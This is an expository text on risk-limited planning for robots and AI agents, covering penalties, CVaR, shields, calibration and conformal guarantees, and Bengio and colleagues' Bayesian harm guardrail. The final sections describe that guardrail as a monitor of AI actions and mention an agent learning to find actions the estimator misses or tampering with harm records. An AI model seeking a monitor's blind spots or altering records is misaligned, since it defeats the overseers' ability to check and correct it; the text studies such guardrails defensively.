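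λ also connects penalties to risk allocation. It is the common rate at which a little more risk would help in each place once the planner has found the best division. An operator with a hundred robots on different jobs could therefore give them all the same λ instead of dividing a limit between them. Each robot would take more risk on jobs where risk gains more, and the robots would not need to coordinate. They would also keep paying for cheap safety improvements after a limit would have been satisfied. The drawback is that the total risk depends on which jobs come up, so the operator can't promise a failure rate in advance.

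### Three policies

Suppose a robot can follow one of three policies, and each completed task earns 1 point.

| Policy | Probability of failure | Completion rate | Score with penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Moderate | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.05λ |
| Bold | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.10λ |

The moderate policy scores higher than the cautious one only if λ is below 6, and higher than the bold one only if λ is above 8, so no value of λ gives it the highest score. If a designer raises the penalty gradually, the failure rate drops straight from 10% to 0 as λ passes 7. Trying a range of penalties, as Moss and colleagues did for BetaZero, can therefore miss the target failure rate however small the steps are.

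A planner that must choose one of the three policies under a 6% limit selects the moderate one and completes half its tasks. It can complete more by choosing between the bold and cautious policies at random before each run. If it picks the bold policy with probability 0.6 and the cautious one otherwise, it fails 6% of the time and completes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%, of its tasks. Even at the moderate policy's failure rate of 5%, an equal mixture of bold and cautious completes 55%. A planner that uses a penalty instead of a limit never selects the moderate policy, because the equal mixture scores higher at any penalty size.

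With mixtures allowed, each extra percentage point of risk adds seven percentage points of completion, so the 6% limit implies λ = 7. But a planner given only λ = 7 scores the cautious policy, the bold policy and every mixture of the two equally, so it needs the limit to determine how often to use the bold policy.

The advantage of randomising can be much larger. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* notes that under a risk limit, deterministic policies can earn arbitrarily less than randomised ones. If the moderate policy didn't exist and the cautious one never completed a task, a deterministic planner with a 6% limit would complete no tasks, while the mixture would complete 54%. The paper's planner, RAMCP, therefore calculates a probability for each action instead of picking one.

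### Rolling dice over danger

Over a hundred runs, the equal mixture fails as often as the moderate policy and completes five more tasks, so an operator who cares only about totals has no reason to reject it.

The objection to randomising is that once the die has landed on "bold", the robot starts a run with a 10% risk under a limit of 6%. If the limit has to hold at every belief, the die doesn't help, because the bold policy breaks the limit whenever it is chosen. Whether randomising is acceptable therefore depends largely on when the limit must hold. Unlike the rover that gets a bad reading and so learns something about the tunnel, the robot learns nothing about the world from the die. After an accident, an investigator would find that the robot had passed over a safer policy because of a random number.

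When people bear the risk, a lottery has the advantage that everyone faces the same 6% before the draw. Permanently assigning riskier robots to some streets and safer ones to others would put all the danger on the same residents. This is a reason to share the risk by lottery, but it doesn't justify taking the risk.

Requiring a deterministic planner doesn't fully prevent gambling, because a deterministic policy can depend on something irrelevant, such as the last digit of a clock, and act boldly on six digits out of ten. A planner that searches for the highest reward under a 6% limit may find such a rule if the clock is among its observations. A designer who objects to gambling therefore needs a limit that applies after each observation. In this example, that limit means completing five fewer tasks per hundred without reducing failures. This seems a poor choice for warehouse robots, but it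 may be justified for a vehicle with passengers, because the designer can then say that every trip met the limit.

### The size of a loss

A probability limit does not account for the size of a loss, so a 1% chance of losing 10 points and a 1% chance of losing 10,000 points both meet a 1% limit.

*Value at risk*, a measure from finance, has the same weakness. At level α, it is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. At 5%, it is 0 in both cases, because the loss is 0 in 99% of runs. A chance constraint is a limit on value at risk, because the loss is above 0 with probability at most α exactly when the value at risk at level α is at most 0.

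*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u du,

where VaR_u is the value at risk at level u. In this example, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 1% with a loss and another 4% without one. The CVaR is therefore 0.01 × 10 / 0.05, or 2, in the first case and 2,000 in the second. With α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, here 0.1 and 100. As α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case, here 10 and 10,000.

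CVaR is also the largest expected loss that can result from raising the probabilities of the worst outcomes, each by a factor of at most 1/α. At α = 5%, a 1% chance of losing 10,000 can become a 20% chance, which again gives 2,000. CVaR therefore provides some protection if the designer has underestimated the probability of a disaster.

CVaR adds nothing to a probability limit if every failure is equally bad. If a failure loses 1 point and everything else loses 0, the CVaR at 5% is the probability of failure divided by 0.05, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting it to 0.2 is the same as limiting the probability of failure to 1%.

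### Which measure should a robot use?

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs the robot may cause. The measure of risk is the size of the deposit, and they argue that any sensible measure should satisfy six axioms:

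- If one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit is at least as large.
- A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
- Multiplying all costs by some factor multiplies the deposit by the same factor.
- Two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits.
- If the two robots' costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
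- The deposit depends only on how likely each cost is, and not on which events cause it.

The only measures that satisfy all six are the average cost, the worst case, CVaR and weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels.

Many roboticists instead add a multiple of the variance to the average cost, which breaks the first axiom. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance. A second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 under the same disturbances, so its cost is never lower and sometimes higher. With a multiple of 1, the second controller still gets the better score, 3.44 against 3.75, because its costs vary less, and the robot picks the worse controller.

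Value at risk breaks only the fourth axiom. Suppose each of two independent robots has a 4% chance of causing 100 in damage. Using value at risk at the 5% level, the agency would require no deposit for either robot alone but 100 for the pair, because the chance of at least one accident is 7.8%. Using CVaR at the same level, it would require 80 for each robot alone and about 103 for the pair.

Value at risk can also fail to reflect a catastrophic cost. Majumdar and Pavone compare costs of 1, 2 and 3 with costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in both cases. At the 30% level, value at risk is 0.01 lower for the second set. In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines to replace value at risk with CVaR for market risk.

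Majumdar and Pavone accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. Their case against them concerns costs that vary in size.

### Objections to tail measures

The argument assumes that costs are measured in money, so someone has to put a price on an injury. If the disaster above should be priced at 100,000 instead of 10,000, its CVaR rises from 2,000 to 20,000, while its probability remains 1%. Designers who chose a probability limit because they couldn't agree on a price would have the same disagreement if they used CVaR.

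Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that the fourth and fifth axioms apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot can't perform the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what a separate deposit for each would mean.

A plan can also fail a CVaR limit before a reading but meet it after every possible reading. Suppose a robot may accept a plan only if the average loss in the worst two thirds of outcomes is at most 20. A reading will reveal one of two equally likely situations. In the first, the plan certainly loses 20. In the second, it loses 40 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise. The CVaR is 20 in either situation, so the robot would accept the plan after any reading. Before the reading, the CVaR is 25, so the robot rejects the plan. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with the same structure and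 regard such behaviour as irrational.

They recommend calculating the measure one step at a time, starting from the end of the mission. In the example, both situations have a value of 20, so the plan has a value of 20 at the start and the conflict disappears. However, the result is harder to interpret and can be extremely cautious. If a loss of 10,000 occurs only after two independent events, each with a probability of 5%, its probability is 0.25% and the CVaR of the whole mission at 5% is 500, but the step-by-step value is 10,000, as if the loss were certain.

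*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) builds this step-by-step measure into three existing POMDP planners. On benchmark problems, the new versions had lower tail risk than the originals, which maximise the average. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) instead applies CVaR to the immediate cost.

### Certainty without probabilities

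In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) look for policies that reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a bad state with probability 0. This is called *almost-sure* safety and success. The robot could conceivably have endless bad luck and never reach the goal, but the probability of this must be zero.

For this requirement, only the *support* of the belief matters, meaning the set of states that the robot can't rule out. At the floor patch, no number of "safe" readings from the usual sensor removes "unsafe" from the support, so the robot is never allowed to cross. With a sensor that never gives a "safe" reading on an unsafe patch, a single "safe" reading would remove "unsafe" from the support and the robot could cross. This would hold even if the sensor gave a "safe" reading on only half of all safe patches.

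Certainty is in one respect easier to plan for than a threshold of 0.95. If the mission has no fixed end, the threshold problem is undecidable, but an algorithm exists for almost-sure safety and success. This is because a POMDP with finitely many states has infinitely many beliefs but only finitely many supports, where a belief's support is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. Thirty states can still have more than a billion supports, and in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the number of states.

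To avoid listing all the supports, Junges and colleagues use a program that works backwards from the goal. It collects supports from which a simple policy is certain to succeed, then uses these to find more. The result is a *winning region*, a set of supports from which the robot can still guarantee safety and success. The program may miss supports that belong in the region, but it never includes one that doesn't. It handled models with billions of supports.

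### How a shield works

A *shield* is a program that checks each action the planner proposes and blocks any that could take the robot out of the winning region. It works with any planner, including one that is still learning by trial and error.

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, give the example of a robot on a slippery grid that moves one square with probability 0.8 and slides two with probability 0.2. The robot is in either the second or the third column, and there is an obstacle in the fifth. The shield blocks a move towards the obstacle, because the robot could slide into it from the third column. It would block the move even if the robot's belief that it was in the third column were only 0.01, which would make the risk of a collision 0.2%.

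Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove that a shield remains valid even if the model's probabilities are wrong, provided the model has exactly the right set of possible transitions. If the shield only has to avoid danger, the model may also include transitions that never occur, which makes the shield stricter. If a real transition is missing from the model, the guarantee no longer holds.

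### When a shield leaves nothing useful to do

A shield that only avoids danger may let a robot enter a place where the shield must block every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require that the goal stay reachable. But a shield can only block actions, so it can't make the robot move towards the goal. If the robot keeps trying every permitted action, it is certain to reach the goal eventually, but there is no upper bound on how long this takes.

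Sometimes an agent's only useful remaining action is to gather information. In Evade, one of Carr and colleagues' test problems, an agent has to reach an exit without meeting a faster robot. At one point the shield blocks two of the agent's moves, and the agent scans the grid instead. The scan narrows down where the robot might be, which can make blocked moves available again.

A sensor that can never rule out a position, such as a neural network that might mistake any position for any other, leaves every position in the support however many observations it makes. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, find that a shield based on supports can be too conservative to use with learned perception. Their own shield goes back to a confidence threshold, permitting an action if its probability of being acceptable is at least a chosen level under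 every belief consistent with their data.

### What the experiments found

Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid problems with REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm. The table shows the average number of safety violations over 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation per episode.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
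| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shielded agents also often learned faster, because they didn't waste episodes on crashes. In a maze of traps, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. Phasing out the shield left few violations, so the agents had learned much of what it enforced, but they no longer had its guarantee. Telling an agent which states were possible, without blocking any actions, was not enough to keep it safe.

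In Evade, the shield made little difference to the reward. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and only 8% with it. Many of the moves that the shield blocked were very unlikely to cause a collision, so unshielded agents could usually make them safely. A probability limit would have allowed at least some of these moves.

Sheng and colleagues added shields to POMCP, the planner that simulates many possible futures. One version checks only the robot's next action, and the other also checks every action in the simulations. On the largest models, a single shield for the whole problem took more than an hour to compute, so they also built shields from smaller parts, such as one for each room. These shields can block a safe route that passes back through an earlier room. The results below are for the shields built from parts. Reaching the goal earns 1,000 points.

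| Problem | No shield: return | No shield: unsafe states entered | Next action checked: return | Simulations checked too: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 9 × 9 grid | 974 | 1.9 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling, 9 × 9 | 742 | 40.0 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuelling, 12 × 12 | −199 | 192.1 | −248 | 934 |
| Rock sampling, 9 × 9 | 1,008 | 1.9 | −119 | 540 |

No shielded robot entered an unsafe state. But checking only the next action gave negative returns on three of these four problems, which suggests that the robots seldom reached the goal. The planner probably kept heading for rewards along routes that the shield would later block. Checking the simulations as well mostly fixed this, and on the larger refuelling grid the shielded robot did far better than the unshielded one. On rock sampling, shielding still reduced the return by nearly half.

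Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so the case for complete safety depends on the proofs. The proofs assume that the robot knows exactly which states are possible, but POMCP represents the belief with a sample of those states. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can miss an unsafe state. With 10,000 samples, a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will be missed 37% of the time.

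### Shields for a probability limit

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can both enforce a limit such as 5% on any planner and avoid interfering with a planner that already meets it. This holds even for a robot that sees the whole state.

Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. Each corridor has a safe exit and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit only in the first corridor meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that never interferes with an acceptable policy would therefore have to permit the fatal exit in each corridor. But then it would also permit a policy that takes the fatal exit in both corridors and always fails, because the shield's decisions depend only on which corridor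 the robot is in.

The shield must therefore make an assumption about the runs it doesn't see. Heck and colleagues tested a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about them, and found that it permitted the same actions as a shield that requires certainty. An optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. They also built shields that start out strict and permit more as they process records of past behaviour. These shields stay within the limit throughout, but may need many records before they become permissive.

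### Conditions that favour each rule

Requiring certainty suits a hazard that a sensor or procedure can rule out completely, such as injury from a machine that can't start while its guard is open. This works only if the designer can list everything that can happen and the robot has something useful to do when it can't rule the hazard out.

A penalty works best for frequent, replaceable losses with a known price, such as damaged parcels. It is also the best of these rules at getting a robot to add safety when doing so barely reduces performance. If losses range from a scratch to a wrecked warehouse, and the operator can express them all in money, CVaR is better than a penalty on the average loss or a limit on the probability of loss. CVaR is a poor choice if the largest figures are guesses, because they will dominate the result.

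A probability limit is most useful when the failure is a single kind of event, people can't agree on how large a penalty to give it, and an operator or regulator wants a failure rate to check.

A designer can also combine the rules. For example, a delivery robot could have a shield that keeps it off a railway crossing unless the signal confirms the line is clear, a limit on the probability of hitting a person, and a penalty for damaged goods. The shield removes actions first, the limit then rules out policies that are too risky, and the penalty helps rank the remaining policies. Each added rule makes it more likely that no action is left, so the robot needs a fallback that all the rules permit.

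## When the probability itself is wrong

A shield that requires certainty needs only a correct list of what can happen. Penalties, tail measures and probability limits also need correct probabilities, which a robot usually gets from a camera, a trained network and a designer's model of the world. If the robot calculates a risk of 4% when the true risk is 12%, a 5% limit allows the action. Such errors can arise when perception is overconfident, the planner counts the same evidence twice, or the world model leaves out the hazard.

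### Overconfident perception

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a robot is calibrated, 95% of the patches it rates 95% likely to be safe are safe. If it crosses only patches it rates at least 95% likely to be safe, at most 5% of its crossings fail.

The designer of the floor-patch robot assumed that the sensor is right 80% of the time. Suppose it is right only 70% of the time on the floors where the robot works. After one "safe" reading the robot still calculates a belief of 0.958 and crosses, but the correct belief is 0.930. Each such crossing has a 7.0% risk, which exceeds the nominal limit of 5%.

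Overconfidence does the most damage at high thresholds. Suppose a network's log odds are always twice as large as they should be:

| Stated probability of safety | Correct probability | Stated risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.667 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.813 | 5% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.1% | 3% |

Raising τ from 0.95 to 0.99 should cut the risk at the threshold by a factor of five, but here it only halves the risk. The designer would have to set τ at 0.997 to hold the true risk to 5%.

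*Recalibration* corrects the stated probabilities. Engineers collect cases in which they know the truth, compare it with the network's probabilities, and fit a correction. In this example, halving every log odds would correct the probabilities exactly. The cases need to come from the conditions in which the robot will work, with enough of them near the threshold. Only about one in 1,000 patches rated 99.9% safe should be unsafe, so a few hundred cases can hardly distinguish 99.9% from 99.5%.

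A network can also be calibrated on average but wrong in the places where a particular robot works. Suppose that, of the patches it gives a 95% probability of being safe, 80% are dry and 20% are wet, and that 99% of the dry ones and 79% of the wet ones are safe. Overall, 95% of the patches are safe, so recalibrating on the pooled cases would not change that probability. But a robot that cleans up spills would fail on 21% of these wet patches.

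The planner's choices add to the problem, because it tends to pick actions whose risk it has underestimated. Suppose ten routes each carry a true risk of 5%, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The estimates are right on average, but a planner that picks the route with the lowest estimate will almost always choose one estimated at 2%, even though its true risk is 5%.

### The same evidence counted twice

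A robot starts with even odds that a path is clear, then views it from two positions. Either view alone would raise the probability to 0.8. If the planner treats the views as independent, it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1, or a probability of about 0.94, which passes a threshold of 0.9. But if the second image shows the same misleading reflection as the first, it adds no information. The probability should still be 0.8, so the risk that the path is blocked is 20%, not the 6% that the planner calculates.

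Most pairs of views fall between these extremes. Suppose the second view simply repeats the first answer in some share of cases and is independent in the rest:

| Share of cases in which the second view repeats the first | Correct belief after two "clear" answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.941 |
| 25% | 0.895 |
| 50% | 0.857 |
| 100% | 0.800 |

Repetition in a quarter of cases is enough to put the correct belief below 0.9. Video makes the error much worse. Ten nearly identical frames, each supporting a probability of only 0.6, combine to 0.98 if the planner treats them as independent, so a robot that stands still for a second could pass a strict threshold.

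RoVLaP's update adds the log odds of each answer from the vision-language model, so it is open to this error. It can also count the model's background assumptions more than once. If the model answers 0.8 for "the cabinet is closed" only because most cabinets are closed, two images that don't show the cabinet would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.94. The "null" answer prevents this only when the model returns it. Azran and colleagues point out that their system's plans may be too cautious because it also ignores correlations between different facts. Ignoring correlations between views of the same fact tends to produce riskier plans than intended.

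A simple remedy is to count a new image only after the camera has moved far enough, or to give each image less weight. Halving the log odds of both views keeps the belief at 0.8, which is right for identical views and too cautious for independent ones. If the designer can model the shared cause, including it in the state is a better remedy. A belief that covers both "the path is clear" and "a reflection is misleading the camera" will barely change when the robot looks again from the same spot. The planner can then assign a higher value to a view from the other side.

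### A hazard missing from the model

Under Bayes' rule, a state that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the robot observes. For example, if the model doesn't include the possibility of rotten floorboards, the robot will attribute every creak to sensor noise.

An initial probability that is too low has a similar effect for a long time. Suppose the designer gives rotten boards a probability of one in a million. With the usual 80% sensor, "unsafe" readings must outnumber "safe" ones by ten before the robot considers rotten boards as likely as not, and it may have crossed long before then.

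When the model includes the hazard but its probabilities may be wrong, a designer can ask how large the error can be before the plan fails. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) finds the largest error in the sensor model at which a fixed policy still meets a required level of performance. For the single floor patch, suppose the robot takes one reading and crosses if the result is "safe", with an execution-risk limit of 0.05. The execution risk is 0.15 times the probability that an unsafe patch produces a "safe" reading. The designer assumed that this probability was 0.2, and the policy stays within the limit as long as the true value is at most one third.

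### What conformal prediction promises

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. It works with any model, including an overconfident one. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gives the standard recipe:

1. Collect n calibration cases with known answers.
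2. Give each case a score that is higher the worse the model's prediction fits the true answer.
3. Find the score q̂ that ranks ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score would be at most q̂.

The guarantee is

Pr(the set for the new case contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be *exchangeable*, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, q̂ is the 95th lowest calibration score. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the sets will be large, which may leave the robot unable to act.

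A lower error probability requires more cases. Vahs and colleagues give the minimum number of cases as (1 − δ)/δ for an error probability of δ, which is 19 for 5% and 999 for 0.1%.

The 95% is an average over both the calibration data and the new case; *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calls this probability *marginal*. A team has only one set of calibration data, so its actual coverage may be below 95%. With 19 cases and α = 0.05, q̂ is the highest of the 19 scores, and there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that it covers less than 90% of future cases. More calibration data reduces this variation in coverage.

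Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over new cases, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. Coverage of 99% on dry floors and 79% on wet ones satisfies a 95% guarantee if four floors in five are dry. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the related point that a conformal set predicting where a system can end up may cover most of the sampled end points yet miss a separate region that the system seldom reaches. If that region is a stairwell, the guarantee can hold while the robot has no protection there.

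A designer also has to check which event the guarantee covers. The study of latent world models, which are learned simulators of what a robot will see next, applies the method to spills. It sets the threshold so that the robot accepts a spill-causing action with probability at most α. The share of accepted actions that cause spills can still exceed α. Suppose α is 5%, half of 100 proposed actions would cause a spill, and the robot accepts 5% of those and 40% of the harmless ones. It accepts 22.5 actions on average, of which 2.5, or about 11%, cause a spill.

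A guarantee for each image is too weak for a whole mission, because 50 images with 95% coverage each can contain several errors. Recent work therefore calibrates whole runs. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) bounds the error in the robot's estimated position at all times simultaneously and enlarges the obstacles to match. Under the paper's assumptions, the robot then avoids the obstacles throughout a finite run with probability at least 1 − α. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) uses sets of possible object labels. With probability at least 1 − α, every set along the whole path contains the true label. The robot plans for the worst label in each set. The paper's result that the robot completes its task also assumes that exploration shrinks the sets enough and that the planner finds a path whenever one exists.

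Exchangeability is hard to maintain in a robot that acts on its own predictions. Scarbro and Mangal note that a new control policy takes the robot to different states from those in the calibration data, which can break a conformal guarantee. Adding a safety threshold also changes the policy. ConstrainedZero adjusts its threshold using a version of conformal prediction for data that change over time. But Moss and colleagues update the threshold with the planner's own risk estimates instead of observed failures, so the updates don't correct a network that underestimates risk.

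### Limits that hold for a set of models

A planner can require its limit to hold for every model in a set, rather than for just one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the basic form for planners that see the whole state. The designer specifies an *uncertainty set* of plausible transition probabilities, such as all those close to an estimate from data, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to hidden states and a finite list of models, such as those of several experts who disagree.

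Suppose three experts agree that the floor-patch sensor reads "safe" on 80% of safe patches, but disagree about how often it reads "safe" on unsafe ones. Their estimates are 10%, 20% and 40%. After one "safe" reading, their beliefs that the patch is safe are 0.978, 0.958 and 0.919. A planner that gives the experts equal weight gets 0.951 and crosses, because this is above the threshold τ = 0.95. A robust planner takes another reading, because the third expert's belief is below τ. If the second reading is also "safe", that belief rises to 0.958 and the robust planner crosses, because all three beliefs are now above τ.

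Scarbro and Mangal build such a set from data. They count how often a perception network gives each output in each true state and put a confidence interval around each frequency. The intervals are wide where data are scarce. In their worked example, an action is safe in only one of two states, and the belief in that state starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the safe state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the other. The updated belief in the safe state is between 0.538 and 0.871. Using the midpoint of each starting interval would give 0.727, enough to allow the action at a threshold of 0.6, but the shield uses the lower bound of 0.538 and blocks it.

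They guarantee that, with a chosen probability over the training data, all the intervals contain the true frequencies. If the intervals do, every action that the shield permits is acceptable with at least the required probability. A new control policy doesn't invalidate the intervals, because they describe the network's errors state by state. But if those errors change, perhaps because of fog that was absent from the data, the true frequencies can fall outside the intervals. The version with the guarantee is also too slow for their largest models. A faster version based on sampling handles larger models but lacks the guarantee.

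*Robust Successor Features* (2026) raises the usual objection that worst-case planning is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. Less cautious methods average over all possible models of the environment, or over only the worst fraction of them, but this requires knowing how probable each model is.

### Blocking actions with a cautious but plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule for limiting what an AI agent may do that lies between the average and the worst case. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit, C. It uses many *theories*, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm, and updates each theory's probability using Bayes' rule.

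Bengio and colleagues assume that one of the theories is right, but it is unknown which. If the guardrail averages the theories' estimates of the probability of harm, the wrong theories can outweigh the one that correctly predicts harm. If it always uses the highest estimate, a wildly implausible theory can block any action. Their guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible given the data.

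To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their current, or *posterior*, probability. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the one in conformal prediction.) The following example has four theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm from the action | In the set at α = 0.1 | In the set at α = 0.05 | In the set at α = 0.01 |
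|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | No | No | Yes |

The estimated harm is 0.02 at α = 0.1, 0.30 at α = 0.05 and 0.90 at α = 0.01. The ordinary average over the theories is 0.054. With a limit of 0.05, a rule that uses the average blocks the action because 0.054 is over the limit, but the "cautious" rule with α = 0.1 permits it, so the rule is cautious only if α is small enough.

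Bengio and colleagues prove how small it has to be. Let i* be the true theory, P(i*) its prior probability before any data, and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. If α < δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

Pr(harm under i*) ≤ the highest Pr(harm) among theories in the plausible set.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to drop out of the set. Bad luck can lower its posterior, but the inverse of the posterior does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this inverse to the price of a stock that investors cannot expect to profit from holding. The probability that such a price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, because otherwise an investor could buy at the start, sell at that level and profit on average. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never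 falls below δ · P(i*), and the theory stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

The true theory must therefore have a prior above zero, and the designer needs some idea of how far above. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005. If the true theory has a prior of zero, no α is low enough, and more data may not help. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a guardrail whose only two theories are that the coin is biased towards heads or towards tails. If the theories put the chance of heads at 80% and 20%, five more heads than tails gives the first a posterior of 0.999. A fair coin will sooner or later produce that lead, and later an equal lead of tails. This repeats forever, so each false theory's posterior comes close to 1 infinitely often.

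They also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm and takes its estimate from the theory with the highest product, which is C in the table. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Another theory can then have the highest product only if its probability of harm is at least as high as the true theory's, so the estimate is again an upper bound. The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent that chooses its own actions, because that agent's observations aren't independent.

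Even perfect records can't distinguish a theory of when harm *occurs* from a theory of when the system *records* harm, because the two make identical predictions until somebody tampers with the records. With a small enough α, both are likely to stay in the plausible set until then. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt at it.

### The exploding bandit

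Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. Each of the 10 arms had a random selection from 10 possible features. A hidden list determined which features were worth a point, and the agent started by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible lists. Each reward was the arm's total points plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

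If a reward exceeded a level E, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. E was the expected average reward of the best arm, which works out at about 4.1. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, so its goal conflicted with safety, much as profit can. An episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The experiment covered 10,000 episodes for different values of C:

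| Guardrail | Estimate it compares with C | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | Harm under the true theory | Near zero at small C, high at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Posterior average | Average harm over all theories | Zero at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Highest harm in a large set | Low, even at larger C | Low |
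| Plausible set, α near 1 | Highest harm in a very small set | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths start to reduce it at C = 0.1 |
| Highest product | Harm under the theory with the highest product | Similar to α near 0 | Similar to α near 0 |

The cheating guardrail used the exact probability of harm and still allowed many deaths at C = 0.1, because C limits the risk of each action, not the total risk over an episode. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation: if every action carried a risk of exactly 0.1, the chance of dying within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%.

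With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action. At the start, if α is below 1/1,024, the plausible set contains all the lists, including one on which every feature adds to the reward. Under that list, an arm with three features has an average reward of 3 and a 13% chance of exploding, and arms with more features are also too risky for a guardrail with C = 0.1. The guardrail therefore rejects every arm with three or more features, or about 95% of all arms, although a three-feature arm explodes only about 2% of the time when averaged over all the lists. If the guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode ends before the agent can collect the data that would rule out the lists that make the arms look too dangerous.

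Intermediate values of α performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that chose arms at random and could not die. For large α, the estimate met this standard far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 0.5, it was usually too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an overestimate matters less.

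The agent in this test had the true theory among its 1,024 candidates and could calculate every posterior exactly. Neither is realistic for a general AI agent. Bengio and colleagues list finding cautious theories, approximating posteriors and controlling overcaution as open problems. They also ask how to stop an agent from learning to find actions whose harm the estimator misses. Such an agent would make the selection problem from the ten routes much worse, because it would search for the estimator's errors instead of coming across them by chance.

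### Later versions of the guardrail

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the guardrail part of a proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. The guardrail would check another AI's actions and reject those whose probability of harm crosses a threshold. The paper adds a second threshold that lets the guardrail refuse to answer questions with a nearly impossible premise, because probabilities conditional on such a premise can be undefined or unreliable.

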